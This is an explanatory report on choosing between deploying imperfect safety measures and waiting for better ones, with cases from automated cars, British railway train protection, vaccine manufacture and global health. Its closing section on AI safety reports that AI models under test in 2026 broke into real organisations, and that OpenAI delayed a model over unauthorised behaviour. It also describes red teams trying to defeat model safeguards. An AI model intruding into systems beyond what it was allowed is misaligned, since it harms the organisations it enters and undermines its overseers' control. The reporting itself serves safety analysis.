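Britain had no comparable air-bag programme, yet did not make wearing front-seat belts compulsory until 1983. The Canadian province of Ontario did so in 1976, which shows that a North American government could pass such a law, but not that air bags held the American states back. In the United States, the power to require belt use lay mainly with the states, while federal regulators set standards for cars, so dropping the air-bag rule would not have put any belt laws in place.

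The air-bag rule later helped belt laws to spread. In July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection, but said she would cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers that wanted to avoid the requirement therefore campaigned for belt laws. New York's governor signed its law the same month, too soon for the order to have been the cause, but most of the other states followed over the next few years.

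## Deploying an imperfect system or waiting for a better one

Besides choosing between different kinds of protection, such as seat belts and air bags, regulators may have to choose between an early and a later version of the same safety system. If they allow the early version, people get some protection at once, but some will die in accidents that a better version would have prevented.

### RAND's model of automated vehicles

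In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared allowing sales of automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves compared the rules in 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives than early release. The results were similar in some futures, but in others waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short run, early release did better in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The exceptions may come from extra travel. If a car is 10% safer per mile but so convenient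 that its owner travels 12% more, deaths rise slightly.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail.

| | Release at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

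Releasing automated cars early lets them drive more miles and encounter more unusual situations, which developers can use to improve the software. Because people replace their cars slowly, an earlier release also means more automated cars on the road at any later date.

The first of these effects is an assumption of the model. According to the documentation, Kalra and Groves' *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), users enter their own estimates of how fast the cars improve and spread, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The model therefore can't show that deployment speeds learning. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

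### Testing the assumptions

A simpler calculation shows which of RAND's assumptions matter most. It assumes that 37,000 people would die on American roads every year without automated cars, about as many as in 2016, and that the cars' safety and share of travel rise in straight lines between the dates in RAND's two futures. The totals are lower than RAND's, mainly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but waiting again saves about half as many lives as early release. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

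| Invented variation | Deaths averted by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Release in 2020, 90% safer only by 2040 | 760,000 |
| Release in 2020, never more than 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Release in 2020, withdrawal in 2025, return in 2050 at 90% safer | 180,000 |
| Wait until 2040, then release at 90% safer | 400,000 |

In the second row, deployment does not speed learning, so the cars become 90% safer in 2040 whether or not they were released earlier. Early release is still far better than waiting, because by 2040 automated cars already drive 40% of all miles and their owners receive the improvement at once. This requires that owners can upgrade the cars they have, and Kalra and Groves made upgradeability one of the inputs to their model.

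Early release does much worse than waiting if the first version never improves. This could happen if manufacturers lost interest once their cars were legal, or if a poor design became the standard. If the early cars never became safer, they would have to be about 45% safer than human drivers from the start to match the result of waiting. A regulator who allows a barely better system therefore needs good reason to expect improvement, and could make continued permission depend on that improvement.

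Waiting could also save more lives if the later cars spread very quickly. If they went on sale in 2035 and accounted for 80% of all miles driven within ten years, they would avert about 800,000 deaths by 2070, slightly more than early release would. But such fast adoption is unlikely because Americans keep their cars for too long.

A backlash is the most serious risk. Kalra warned that public anger over one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the table, cars withdrawn in 2025 have averted only about 2,600 deaths because few people own one by then. If the backlash also delays their return until 2050, early release saves 220,000 fewer lives than waiting, whereas without a backlash it saves 380,000 more. The two policies save the same expected number of lives if the chance of such a backlash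 is about 63%. This assumes that waiting carries no risk of a backlash, which favors waiting, since even nearly perfect cars will eventually kill someone.

### Comparing automated cars with measures already available

RAND's two policies both concern automated cars, but a government can also make ordinary driving safer. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves rear-end crashes, according to the driverless-taxi company Waymo. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so the system prevents about 12% of the total. An automated car that was only 10% safer than today's average driver would crash slightly more often than an ordinary car with automatic braking. The effect on deaths is smaller, because rear-end crashes are less likely to kill than most other kinds.

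Speed enforcement can work faster still, since it affects every car on the road. A common rule of thumb in road-safety research is that a 1% fall in average speed reduces fatal crashes by about 4%. By that rule, slowing traffic by 2.5% would save about as many lives as replacing every car with a 10% safer one.

These measures reduce the number of deaths that automated cars can still prevent. That makes both early and late release less valuable, so it doesn't strengthen the case for waiting for better automated cars. It mainly weakens the case for devoting public money or political effort to the cars first. Waymo argues that society need not choose, since private investors pay for most automated driving. That is right about money, but politicians could still use the prospect of driverless cars as an excuse to avoid unpopular speed cameras. RAND's *The Road to Zero* combines the measures in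 its vision of 2050, with roads designed to slow traffic, automatic braking in nearly all cars and widespread use of vehicles that largely drive themselves.

### Crash data from driverless services

RAND imagined automated cars going on sale to the public in 2020. Waymo instead opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and later expanded to other cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

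Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same parts of the same cities. It takes the human figures from police records and raises the injury crash count to account for the roughly one-third that drivers never report. Waymo employees have also published peer-reviewed research on this question, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles.

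The main independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. This was necessary because driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers do not report about half of their crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the results.

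| | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | Not a headline measure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not in the summary |

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 police-reportable crashes in Waymo's driverless operation. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, at the rate of 4.06 per million miles given by Smart Cities Dive. Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, but the researchers would have had to miss about two-thirds of Waymo's crashes for it to have a crash rate no better than that of human drivers.

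The IIHS results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistent standards for what is reportable. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Other companies publish no comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's results are not evidence that their cars are safe.

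As the Streetsblog headline implies, the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo therefore compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newer cars, so the older cars in the overall average explain little of its advantage. But Waymo helped conduct the study, and nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

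The largest remaining gap in the evidence is about deaths. At the national average, human drivers would be involved in roughly three fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A company with the same rate would have about a one in twenty chance of having none over that distance, so even a record of no fatal crashes would be only moderate evidence of an improvement. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference.

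On city streets in good weather, Waymo's cars appear to have passed RAND's 10% threshold easily and may be near the 75% one, at least for injuries. RAND's question is still open for freeways, snow and other companies' cars.

### Whether the cars learn from driving

The *Los Angeles Times* article "California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways" (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars. RAND's learning mechanism predicts such a decline in the rate. But US regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025, which could also have lowered the rate.

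A Waymo software update is a less encouraging case. The company made the update in late 2025 because its cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations known to regulators happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March.

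Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. In May 2026 the company suspended freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. In November three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways until the company shows that it has solved the problem (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but they still show that driving more miles can reveal a fault without leading to a quick fix.

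California's order is an alternative to RAND's two policies. Waymo can keep operating on surface streets, where the evidence is good, and it plans to continue testing on freeways with trained drivers behind the wheel. Developers can therefore keep learning about construction zones with less danger to workers there. Supervised testing is expensive and covers fewer miles, so this approach probably slows learning somewhat, but it makes a serious crash and any resulting backlash less likely.

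Backlash has already ended some programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. The rest of the industry continued, so the damage was much smaller than that of the 25-year withdrawal in the hypothetical calculation.

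### British train protection after Clapham

Software updates can turn an automated car into the later version. Early equipment often can't be upgraded this way, so the better system has to replace it. Britain's railways faced this harder form of the choice when they tried to stop trains from passing red signals.

In December 1988 a train collision near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, recommended fitting the whole network with *automatic train protection* (ATP), which monitors a train's speed continuously and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. He wanted this done within five years of choosing a system, and White (1999), in *Changing policy on safety*, describes the transport secretary's response as equally unambiguous.

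*Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history from Britain's rail regulator, points out that Automatic Train Protection (ATP) would not have prevented the Clapham crash, which resulted from a signalling fault. The case for ATP rested on other accidents, such as two in March 1989 that killed seven people in total after drivers passed red signals.

British Rail tried automatic train protection (ATP) on two routes and published estimates of its costs and benefits in 1994. The next year the government dropped the plan to install it across the whole network because of the cost (Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*). In a 1995 parliamentary debate (Hansard), the opposition politician Michael Meacher argued for fitting ATP to the busiest 30% of the network, which he said would protect 80% of passenger travel and could have saved dozens of lives in five years.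 It was sensible to argue for starting where the benefit was greatest, but he exaggerated the number of lives, since only about ten people had died over that period in accidents ATP was meant to prevent.

Worse accidents followed. The main collisions after trains passed red signals in the 1990s were these:

| Collision | Year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 1991 | 4 |
| Cowden | 1994 | 5 |
| Watford | 1996 | 1 |
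| Southall | 1997 | 7 |
| Ladbroke Grove | 1999 | 31 |

More than 350 people were also injured at Ladbroke Grove, according to ORR, the rail regulator. The express train at Southall carried ATP equipment from the trial, but the equipment was switched off. To prevent that crash, the railway needed to train drivers and keep the system running, as well as spend money.

### The cheaper system

The cheaper alternative was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Transmitters on the track near a red signal trigger the brakes if a train passes the signal or approaches it too fast. TPWS checks trains only at selected places and is less reliable at high speeds. Estimates at the time suggested it would prevent about 70% of the deaths that full ATP would.

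The government had already chosen TPWS before the Ladbroke Grove crash, and presented the regulations to Parliament eight weeks earlier, on 10 August 1999 (Hansard, 2000). At the time, it expected the system to cost £130–155 million, but by November 2000 the industry's estimate was about £330 million (Hansard, 2000). Even at that price, TPWS cost a fraction of what full ATP would have.

Victims' families called the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) "second-rate" and pressed for Automatic Train Protection (ATP) or something more advanced, The Independent reported. Sir David Davies, whom the government asked to review the options, nevertheless recommended continuing with TPWS at 12,000 signals and speed restrictions (Railway Gazette). In 2001 a joint inquiry led by John Uff and Lord Cullen supported fitting TPWS across the network by the end of 2003, according to a ministerial answer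 in Hansard. Railway companies met that deadline.

Uff and Cullen saw TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years. The permanent solution was to be the *European Train Control System* (ETCS), a common standard that includes full ATP. They wanted it on the East Coast and Great Western main lines by 2006, and on all trains running faster than 100 mph by 2010 (Informed Sources (2019)).

This did not happen, and by 2025 only a few main-line routes used ETCS, among them the Cambrian line in Wales and the central Thameslink section in London. Engineers were still fitting it on the East Coast. TPWS is the standard protection on most of the network, and the regulator expects it to remain in use for many years.

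### Whether the stopgap delayed the full system

The British government first gave up on ATP four years before it required TPWS, so TPWS did not cause that decision. But TPWS probably weakened the case for ETCS later. Suppose full protection would prevent ten deaths a year on its own. If a stopgap already prevents seven of them, the full system prevents only three more, and at the same price each death it averts costs more than three times as much. A government can then postpone the better system even if its calculations are correct.

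ETCS had other problems that would have delayed it anyway. Network Rail owns the track, while other companies own or operate the trains, and all of them have to install matching equipment and train their staff. Replacing signals is also cheapest when they wear out, which spreads the work over decades. The joint inquiry had found little evidence of long-term planning even before TPWS was in place. Nobody can separate these causes precisely, but cost and coordination probably mattered more than the stopgap.

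Even if TPWS did delay ETCS, fitting it was very likely better than waiting. From the start of 2004 to the end of 2026, a system that prevents 70% of the deaths saves as many lives as 16 years of full protection. Without TPWS, ETCS would have had to cover the whole network by late 2010 to save more lives over the same period. Uff and Cullen hoped it would protect only the fastest trains by then, and the railway had still not achieved this fifteen years later.

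Full protection also has limits. In October 2024 a train on the Cambrian line, which has ETCS, slid on slippery rails near Talerddig and hit another train, and a passenger died.

TPWS may not have been the best use of the money. If deaths had continued at the 1990s rate without it, TPWS would have prevented about 77 by the end of 2026, at roughly £4.3 million each, not counting maintenance. The Ladbroke Grove crash accounts for almost two-thirds of the deaths behind that rate, and excluding it raises the cost to about £12 million per death prevented. British road planners at the time valued preventing a death at little more than £1 million, so a government free to move the money could probably have saved more people by spending it on road safety.

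## Dividing a budget between deployment and development

Most decision-makers who have an available intervention and a promised solution should fund both, because each kind of spending brings diminishing returns. In deployment, the last people are the hardest to reach, as with bed nets. In development, the first research grants can go to the best candidates, while later ones go to weaker candidates or pay for duplicated work. Britain funded both when it fitted the Train Protection and Warning System across its railways and continued to spend slowly on the system meant to replace it.

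In the best division, the last unit of money spent on deployment averts as much expected harm as the last unit spent on development. If the last million spent on clinics averts 300 deaths and would avert 500 if spent on research, moving it saves 200 more people, and the planner should keep moving money until the gap closes. This comparison requires the planner to estimate how many deaths research would avert.

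### The value of hastening arrival

Extra research money may not change whether a solution can work, but it can bring the arrival date forward. If it does so by Δ years and the solution works, patients have the solution for Δ more years. In each of those years, it averts (b − a)D more deaths than the available intervention it replaces. Without discounting, the gain is:

Expected deaths averted = p(b − a)DΔ

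In the invented disease example, getting the solution a year sooner averts 0.8 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,000 deaths if the available intervention is in place. If patients have nothing in the meantime, a is zero and getting it a year sooner averts 6,400. The arrival rate λ doesn't affect these figures, because without discounting a year gained is worth the same whether the solution was five years away or fifty. With a 3% discount rate, the 4,000 falls to about 3,100.

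Speeding up a new solution is therefore worth less when the intervention it will replace already works well. If a ministry found a way to avert 60% of deaths with the available intervention instead of 30%, getting the new solution a year sooner would avert only 1,600 more deaths.

This doesn't happen when the new solution only adds to the old one. If the available intervention protects adults and the new one protects children, finishing the new one a year sooner is worth the same whatever the ministry does for adults. Many real pairs overlap partly. A vaccine that prevented 80% of the deaths that the available intervention doesn't prevent would avert 5,600 a year, and having it a year sooner would be worth 4,480 averted deaths.

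### A worked division

Suppose other funders pay for the core research, and one funder has $9 million to divide this year, which is the yearly cost of the full available intervention in the invented example. The table gives an invented return for each additional $1.5 million, assuming that getting the technical solution a year sooner averts 4,000 deaths.

| Step | Deaths averted by deployment | Time gained by development | Deaths averted by development |
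|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,100 | 3 months | 1,000 |
| Second | 700 | 2 months | 670 |
| Third | 500 | 1 month | 330 |
| Fourth | 400 | ½ month | 170 |
| Fifth | 200 | ¼ month | 80 |
| Sixth | 100 | ¼ month | 80 |

Of the six steps that avert the most deaths, four are deployment and two are development. This division averts about 4,370 deaths, compared with 3,000 if all the money goes to deployment and about 2,330 if it all goes to development. Moving a third step to development would lower the total, because it would avert 330 deaths there, while the last step of deployment averts 400.

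Comparing small shifts in a budget can mislead when money only works in large amounts. Suppose spending on development achieves nothing until the funder pays $4.5 million for a whole trial, which makes the solution available six months sooner. A planner who moved $1.5 million at a time would see no return from the first step and would never fund the trial. Comparing the two uses at the full $4.5 million avoids this mistake. In this example, spending that amount on either deployment or development averts 4,300 deaths.

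The rule also assumes that one person controls both budgets, which is rare. A ministry that does not control the research budget can still apply the rule to its own budget, allowing for how other funders will respond. If a donor would fill three-quarters of any gap the ministry left in deployment funding, moving $1 million from deployment to research would reduce spending on patient care by only $250,000.

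Staff are harder to move between deployment and development than money is, because nurses cannot become virologists within a budget year. When only a few dozen specialists can do the development work, extra funding mostly raises their pay or draws them away from other projects, and further increases soon stop speeding up development.

### Manufacture before approval

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, spent a very large sum to get vaccines sooner. Companies usually build most of their manufacturing capacity after a vaccine succeeds in trials, because if they build earlier and the vaccine fails, they can be left with a plant they don't need. The US government took on much of that risk so that companies could start large-scale manufacture while trials were still running.

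According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office report, five of the six vaccine companies had begun commercial-scale production by January 2021. Americans received the first doses on 14 December 2020, three days after the first authorisation. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they had agreed to supply by the end of March.

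Published totals for the programme differ, probably because they cover different things. GAO reported that about $13 billion had been committed by the end of 2020. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives $18 billion for six vaccine candidates. A Reuters story carried by Rappler gives more than $30 billion, including vaccine purchases.

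Athey and colleagues estimated what early manufacture was worth to the whole world. One course is the full set of doses for one person.

| Worldwide capacity | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| 3 billion courses a year, built after approval | $15.8 trillion |
| 3 billion courses a year, built during trials | $18.8 trillion |
| 6 billion courses a year, built during trials | $21.4 trillion |

Starting three months earlier is worth $3.0 trillion in this model, and doubling the capacity adds another $2.6 trillion. Returns diminish steeply, from about $6,200 of harm averted per course for the first 3 billion courses of yearly capacity to about $870 for the next 3 billion. But even $870 is far more than the $4–60 that buyers paid for a course, which suggests that governments bought too little. In a related model by the same group, the preferred option was to back 27 candidates, at more than three times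 the cost of Warp Speed.

Early manufacture can be worthwhile even for a vaccine that will probably fail. On these figures, it gains about $1,000 per course of yearly capacity if the vaccine works and wastes the cost of the plant if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of success, the expected gain equals the expected loss when capacity costs $250 per course (0.2 × 1,000 = 0.8 × 250). This break-even cost is lower if another successful vaccine would have met the same need.

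The $3.0 trillion figure is much less certain than it looks. A simpler version of the calculation reaches the same figure by multiplying $1 trillion of harm a month by three months, and the three months are an assumption. The figure also includes the benefit of early building by every company in the world, so dividing it by Warp Speed's budget would not give the programme's rate of return. Still, a gain one-tenth as large would be $300 billion, many times what the American government spent.

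Money could not remove every delay. One manufacturer told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two plants. Spending on factories, supplies and training before a pandemic would probably have saved more time per dollar.

How governments pay also affects the time gained. A company paid only when its vaccine succeeds will build too little capacity, because the price of a dose is far below its value to society, while one paid only for its factory has little reason to hurry. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends that buyers fund capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, but keep some reward for speed.

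### Research and delivery in global health

Nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine to replace in 2020, which made haste especially valuable. The balance can be very different when a good treatment exists and many patients don't receive it. Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, calculated how much better a new drug would have to be to do as much good as giving the old one to everybody who needs it:

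Efficacy needed = efficacy of the old drug / share of eligible patients who receive it

They applied this to two common drugs in the United States: aspirin, which reduces repeat strokes, and statins, which lower cholesterol and reduce deaths from heart disease.

| | Aspirin after a stroke | Statins for heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy of the old drug | 23% | 24% |
| Eligible patients who received it | 58% | 33% |
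| Efficacy a new drug would need | 40% | Over 72% |

The newer alternatives to aspirin were only 10–12% more effective than aspirin, which would raise effectiveness from 23% to about 26%. For statins, Woolf and Johnson estimated that a reminder on patients' charts could save seven times as many lives as a more potent drug, though they relied on one trial for the effect of reminders.

They acknowledge that full delivery is rarely possible. Their conclusion about aspirin holds even if better delivery closes only half the gap, because a new drug would still need an efficacy of about 31%. A larger weakness is that they compared benefits without fully comparing costs. The older statins also came from laboratory research, so a country that had always put delivery first might not have had them.

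A planner can use the same arithmetic to correct an estimate of b. A new drug will often reach patients through the same clinics that failed to deliver the old one, so b should reflect the coverage the new drug will achieve rather than its efficacy in a trial.

Evidence on child deaths also favours delivery. Leroy and colleagues estimated that new technologies could prevent only about a third as many deaths as full use of existing measures. When 91 experts scored 205 research questions for *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, nine of the top ten concerned better delivery of known measures. These results give good reason to doubt that new technology should get nearly all the grants for research on preventing child deaths, but they cannot show what its share should be, because neither measures the return on the next million dollars.

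Some research makes an available intervention cheaper, so the research saves money during deployment. *2025 Goalkeepers Report* (Gates, 2025) gives the example of a pneumonia vaccine. WHO now accepts two doses instead of three in countries with established programmes, which could save about $2 billion by 2050. In Zambia, a digital map that guides insecticide teams to the highest-risk places cut the cost of each malaria case prevented by more than 20%.

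When money is short, Gates would fund proven measures first, then innovations that save money, while continuing to support next-generation tools. His foundation's modelling suggests that new malaria tools could save 5.7 million children by 2045, and that a 20% cut in health aid could lead to 12 million more child deaths. He does not say what the tools would cost to develop, so a donor cannot use these figures to work out how to divide a budget.

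Funders with different deadlines can reasonably divide their money differently. In *Addressing global health priorities*, Rudan, Marušić and Campbell (2012) expect urgent deadlines to favour existing measures and longer ones to favour riskier research. They suggest private donors can back unusual ideas and accept that most will fail, while governments should spread their money over proven measures and a few promising new ones.

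### When to fund the less certain measure

Many donors choose the better-proven of two measures even when their estimated cost-effectiveness is similar. In *When should global health actors prioritise more uncertain interventions?*, Pierson and Verguet (2023) accept that this choice often produces more health, but reject it as a general policy.

Estimates based on little data are often too favourable, which is a reason for caution. GiveWell found that one influential estimate for deworming greatly overstated the benefit. A donor should therefore combine each estimate with a *prior*, a belief about how well interventions of that kind usually work, and give the estimate less weight when it is based on little data.

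Suppose new measures usually avert 100 deaths per million dollars, and a study of one new measure estimates 400. If the study's estimate has the same variance as the prior of 100, the best guess is halfway between them, at 250. If its variance is three times as large, the study gets only a quarter of the weight and the best guess is 175. A donor who could avert 200 deaths per million dollars with a proven measure should fund the new one in the first case and the proven one in the second.

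How sceptical to be depends on the field. Pierson and Verguet report that new vaccines are ten times as likely as new cancer drugs to get from a phase I trial to approval, so a donor who marked down both equally would underfund vaccines. They would also accept more uncertainty in three other situations:

- **The donor will learn something useful.** Trying a little-studied measure can guide later spending, as in the calculations of the value of information. But some measures are uncertain because they are hard to study, and funding those may teach the donor little.
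- **The uncertainty is unavoidable.** Nobody can test a campaign for higher tobacco taxes as precisely as a drug. Donors who insist on that standard will never fund such work, however much good it does.
- **The donor can stop.** A donor who starts paying for HIV treatment cannot withdraw without endangering patients, so that commitment needs more confidence at the start.

Fairness can matter too. American funders spend ten times as much per patient on research into cystic fibrosis as on research into sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black patients. If donors paid only for well-studied measures, sickle cell patients would be neglected in care as well as research. Pierson and Verguet argue mostly from reasoning and do not test whether donors who follow their advice achieve more.

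### Review triggers

The right way to divide the budget can change as evidence comes in. A *review trigger* is an observation, named in advance, that prompts a review of the ranking. The worked example of a division shows how to choose a trigger.

If years pass without the promised solution arriving, the chance that it can work falls, and so does the value of speeding it up. The funder's second step of development, which gains two months, competes with a fifth step of deployment that would avert 200 deaths. The second step of development is worth keeping until the chance that the solution can work drops below 24%, which would take about 25 years at the invented arrival rate. The first step, which gains three months, is worth keeping until the chance drops below 8%, which would take about 38 years.

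A fall from 80% to 40% should therefore not change this budget, provided the same money still buys the same amount of time. A funder who cut development after every piece of bad news would cut too early. Good news about the available intervention can also be a reason to cut development, since it reduces what the replacement would add.

*Using health technology assessment to set priority, inform target product profiles* (Wang, Rattanavipapong and Teerawattananon, 2021) describes value-for-money targets for new medical products. At a minimum, a product should be good value compared with current standard practice. A stricter target is good value compared with the best alternative, including a rival product that has only just appeared. The paper was written for inventors who want health services to pay for their products, but the targets would also make useful triggers for a funder, who could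 stop paying for development once a product no longer seems likely to meet the minimum.

### Why stopping rules fail

A *stopping rule* ends development funding after a stated failure, such as a missed date for enrolling patients in a trial. One missed date is usually too little evidence to justify stopping. If workable projects miss 40% of their milestones and unworkable ones miss 80%, each miss halves the odds that the project can work. An initial 80% chance falls to 67% after one miss, 50% after two, 33% after three and 20% after four. In the invented budget, the fourth miss would be the first to justify a cut.

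People often ignore such rules because they have already spent so much. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company. Its project to build a plane that radar could not detect was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better one. About 85% of participants said they would spend the remaining money to finish it. In a second group, which read about the same poor prospects but no earlier spending, only 17% said they would invest.

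Finishing a late project can still be right, because the funder only has to weigh the remaining cost against the benefits. If a project needs another $20 million and is expected to produce benefits worth $30 million, the funder should continue, however much it has already spent. But the developers may say they need "another $20 million" every year. Each renewal looks sensible by itself, and the funder may end up paying far more than $30 million. A funder can guard against this by adjusting each new estimate for the errors in earlier ones.

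Managers can also escape a rule by changing the benchmark it uses. American law requires the Pentagon to cancel a major weapons programme if its unit cost rises 25% above the current baseline, unless the defense secretary certifies that the programme is essential and meets other conditions. The Pentagon could reset the baseline after an overrun, which made later overruns look smaller, so Congress added a second test in 2006 that uses the original baseline. The secretary can still exempt a programme, and in July 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile although its estimated cost had risen by 81%.

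Certification may have been the right decision for Sentinel, but a stopping rule is weak protection against optimism if the programme's own department can waive it. A funder can strengthen such a rule by keeping the original milestones on record, giving the decision to someone with no stake in the project, and ending the funding automatically unless that person renews it. The funder can reasonably raise a target because the alternatives have improved, but lowering it because the project is late defeats the target's purpose.

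### Adaptive pathways

Planners who expect several such decisions can map them in advance, a method called *adaptive pathways planning*. They list the possible measures, estimate the conditions under which each would no longer be good enough, and estimate when those conditions could occur. Subtracting the time needed to put the next measure in place gives the date by which they have to decide, which they revise as conditions change.

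England's Environment Agency uses this method to protect London from flooding. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, lets the agency maintain and raise existing defences first and choose later between improving the Thames Barrier and building a new one, depending on how fast the sea rises. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences.

After its ten-year review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now plans to choose by 2040 how to protect London after about 2070. This is good evidence that a public body can maintain such a plan and revise it using its own measurements, though it doesn't yet show that a government will pay for an expensive new barrier when one is needed.

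A single trial result can transform the prospects of a solution in development, whereas sea level changes slowly, so the time needed to act matters more here. In the invented example, if factories take two years to build and construction starts only after approval, 10,000 people (5,000 a year) die who could have lived. Before the trial results arrive, the funder should decide which early results would justify starting construction. It should also sign contracts for the available intervention that are short enough to end when the factories open.

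## AI safety measures in use and solutions still in research

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also divide their money and staff between measures available now and solutions still in research. They can test a model before releasing it, restrict who uses it, or pause training. They can also fund research on aligning systems more capable than people. The evidence for either kind of spending is weaker than in medicine. Researchers have measured how many malaria cases a bed net prevents, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI safety test, partly because the worst harms have not happened. Outsiders can mostly check only whether a measure finds faults, whether companies act on them, and how much acting on them costs.

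### Two meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

In AI safety, people use "near-term" and "long-term" for two distinctions. One separates harms that AI causes today, such as discrimination, from catastrophes it might cause later. The other separates measures that people can use now from solutions still in research. Guarding a model against theft by terrorists is possible now but protects against a future catastrophe. A method that removed every bias from a model would address a present harm, but researchers would first have to invent it.

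People disagree about whether work on present harms competes with work on future catastrophe. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, an article on the Future of Life Institute's site, Krakovna (2018) argued that it mostly does not, because donors interested in advanced AI were unlikely to fund anything else, few researchers had switched fields, and some problems, such as working out how a model reaches its answers, matter to both. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that the two efforts could inform each other in theory. But they argue that this fails when people multiply a small chance of extinction by countless future lives, because no present harm can then compare. They point to $336 million that one foundation has given to research focused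 on alignment. That doesn't show the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, but Krakovna wrote when the field was very small, and competition for officials' attention is probably stronger now.

### Testing, restricting and securing models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to testing its models. Evaluators first set tasks that require a dangerous skill, such as attacking computer networks. If the model does badly, they can argue that it is unable to cause that kind of harm. If it does well, the company adds safeguards and a *red team* tries to defeat them. The red team may know exactly how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the red team's work shows how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that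 relating the result to overall risk needs more research.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its new model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, notes that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by 19 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks for a newer model. That is a modest inconvenience, though nobody can say how much harm the decision averted.

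Testing AI models caused harm in 2026, when models under evaluation broke into real organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Target | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
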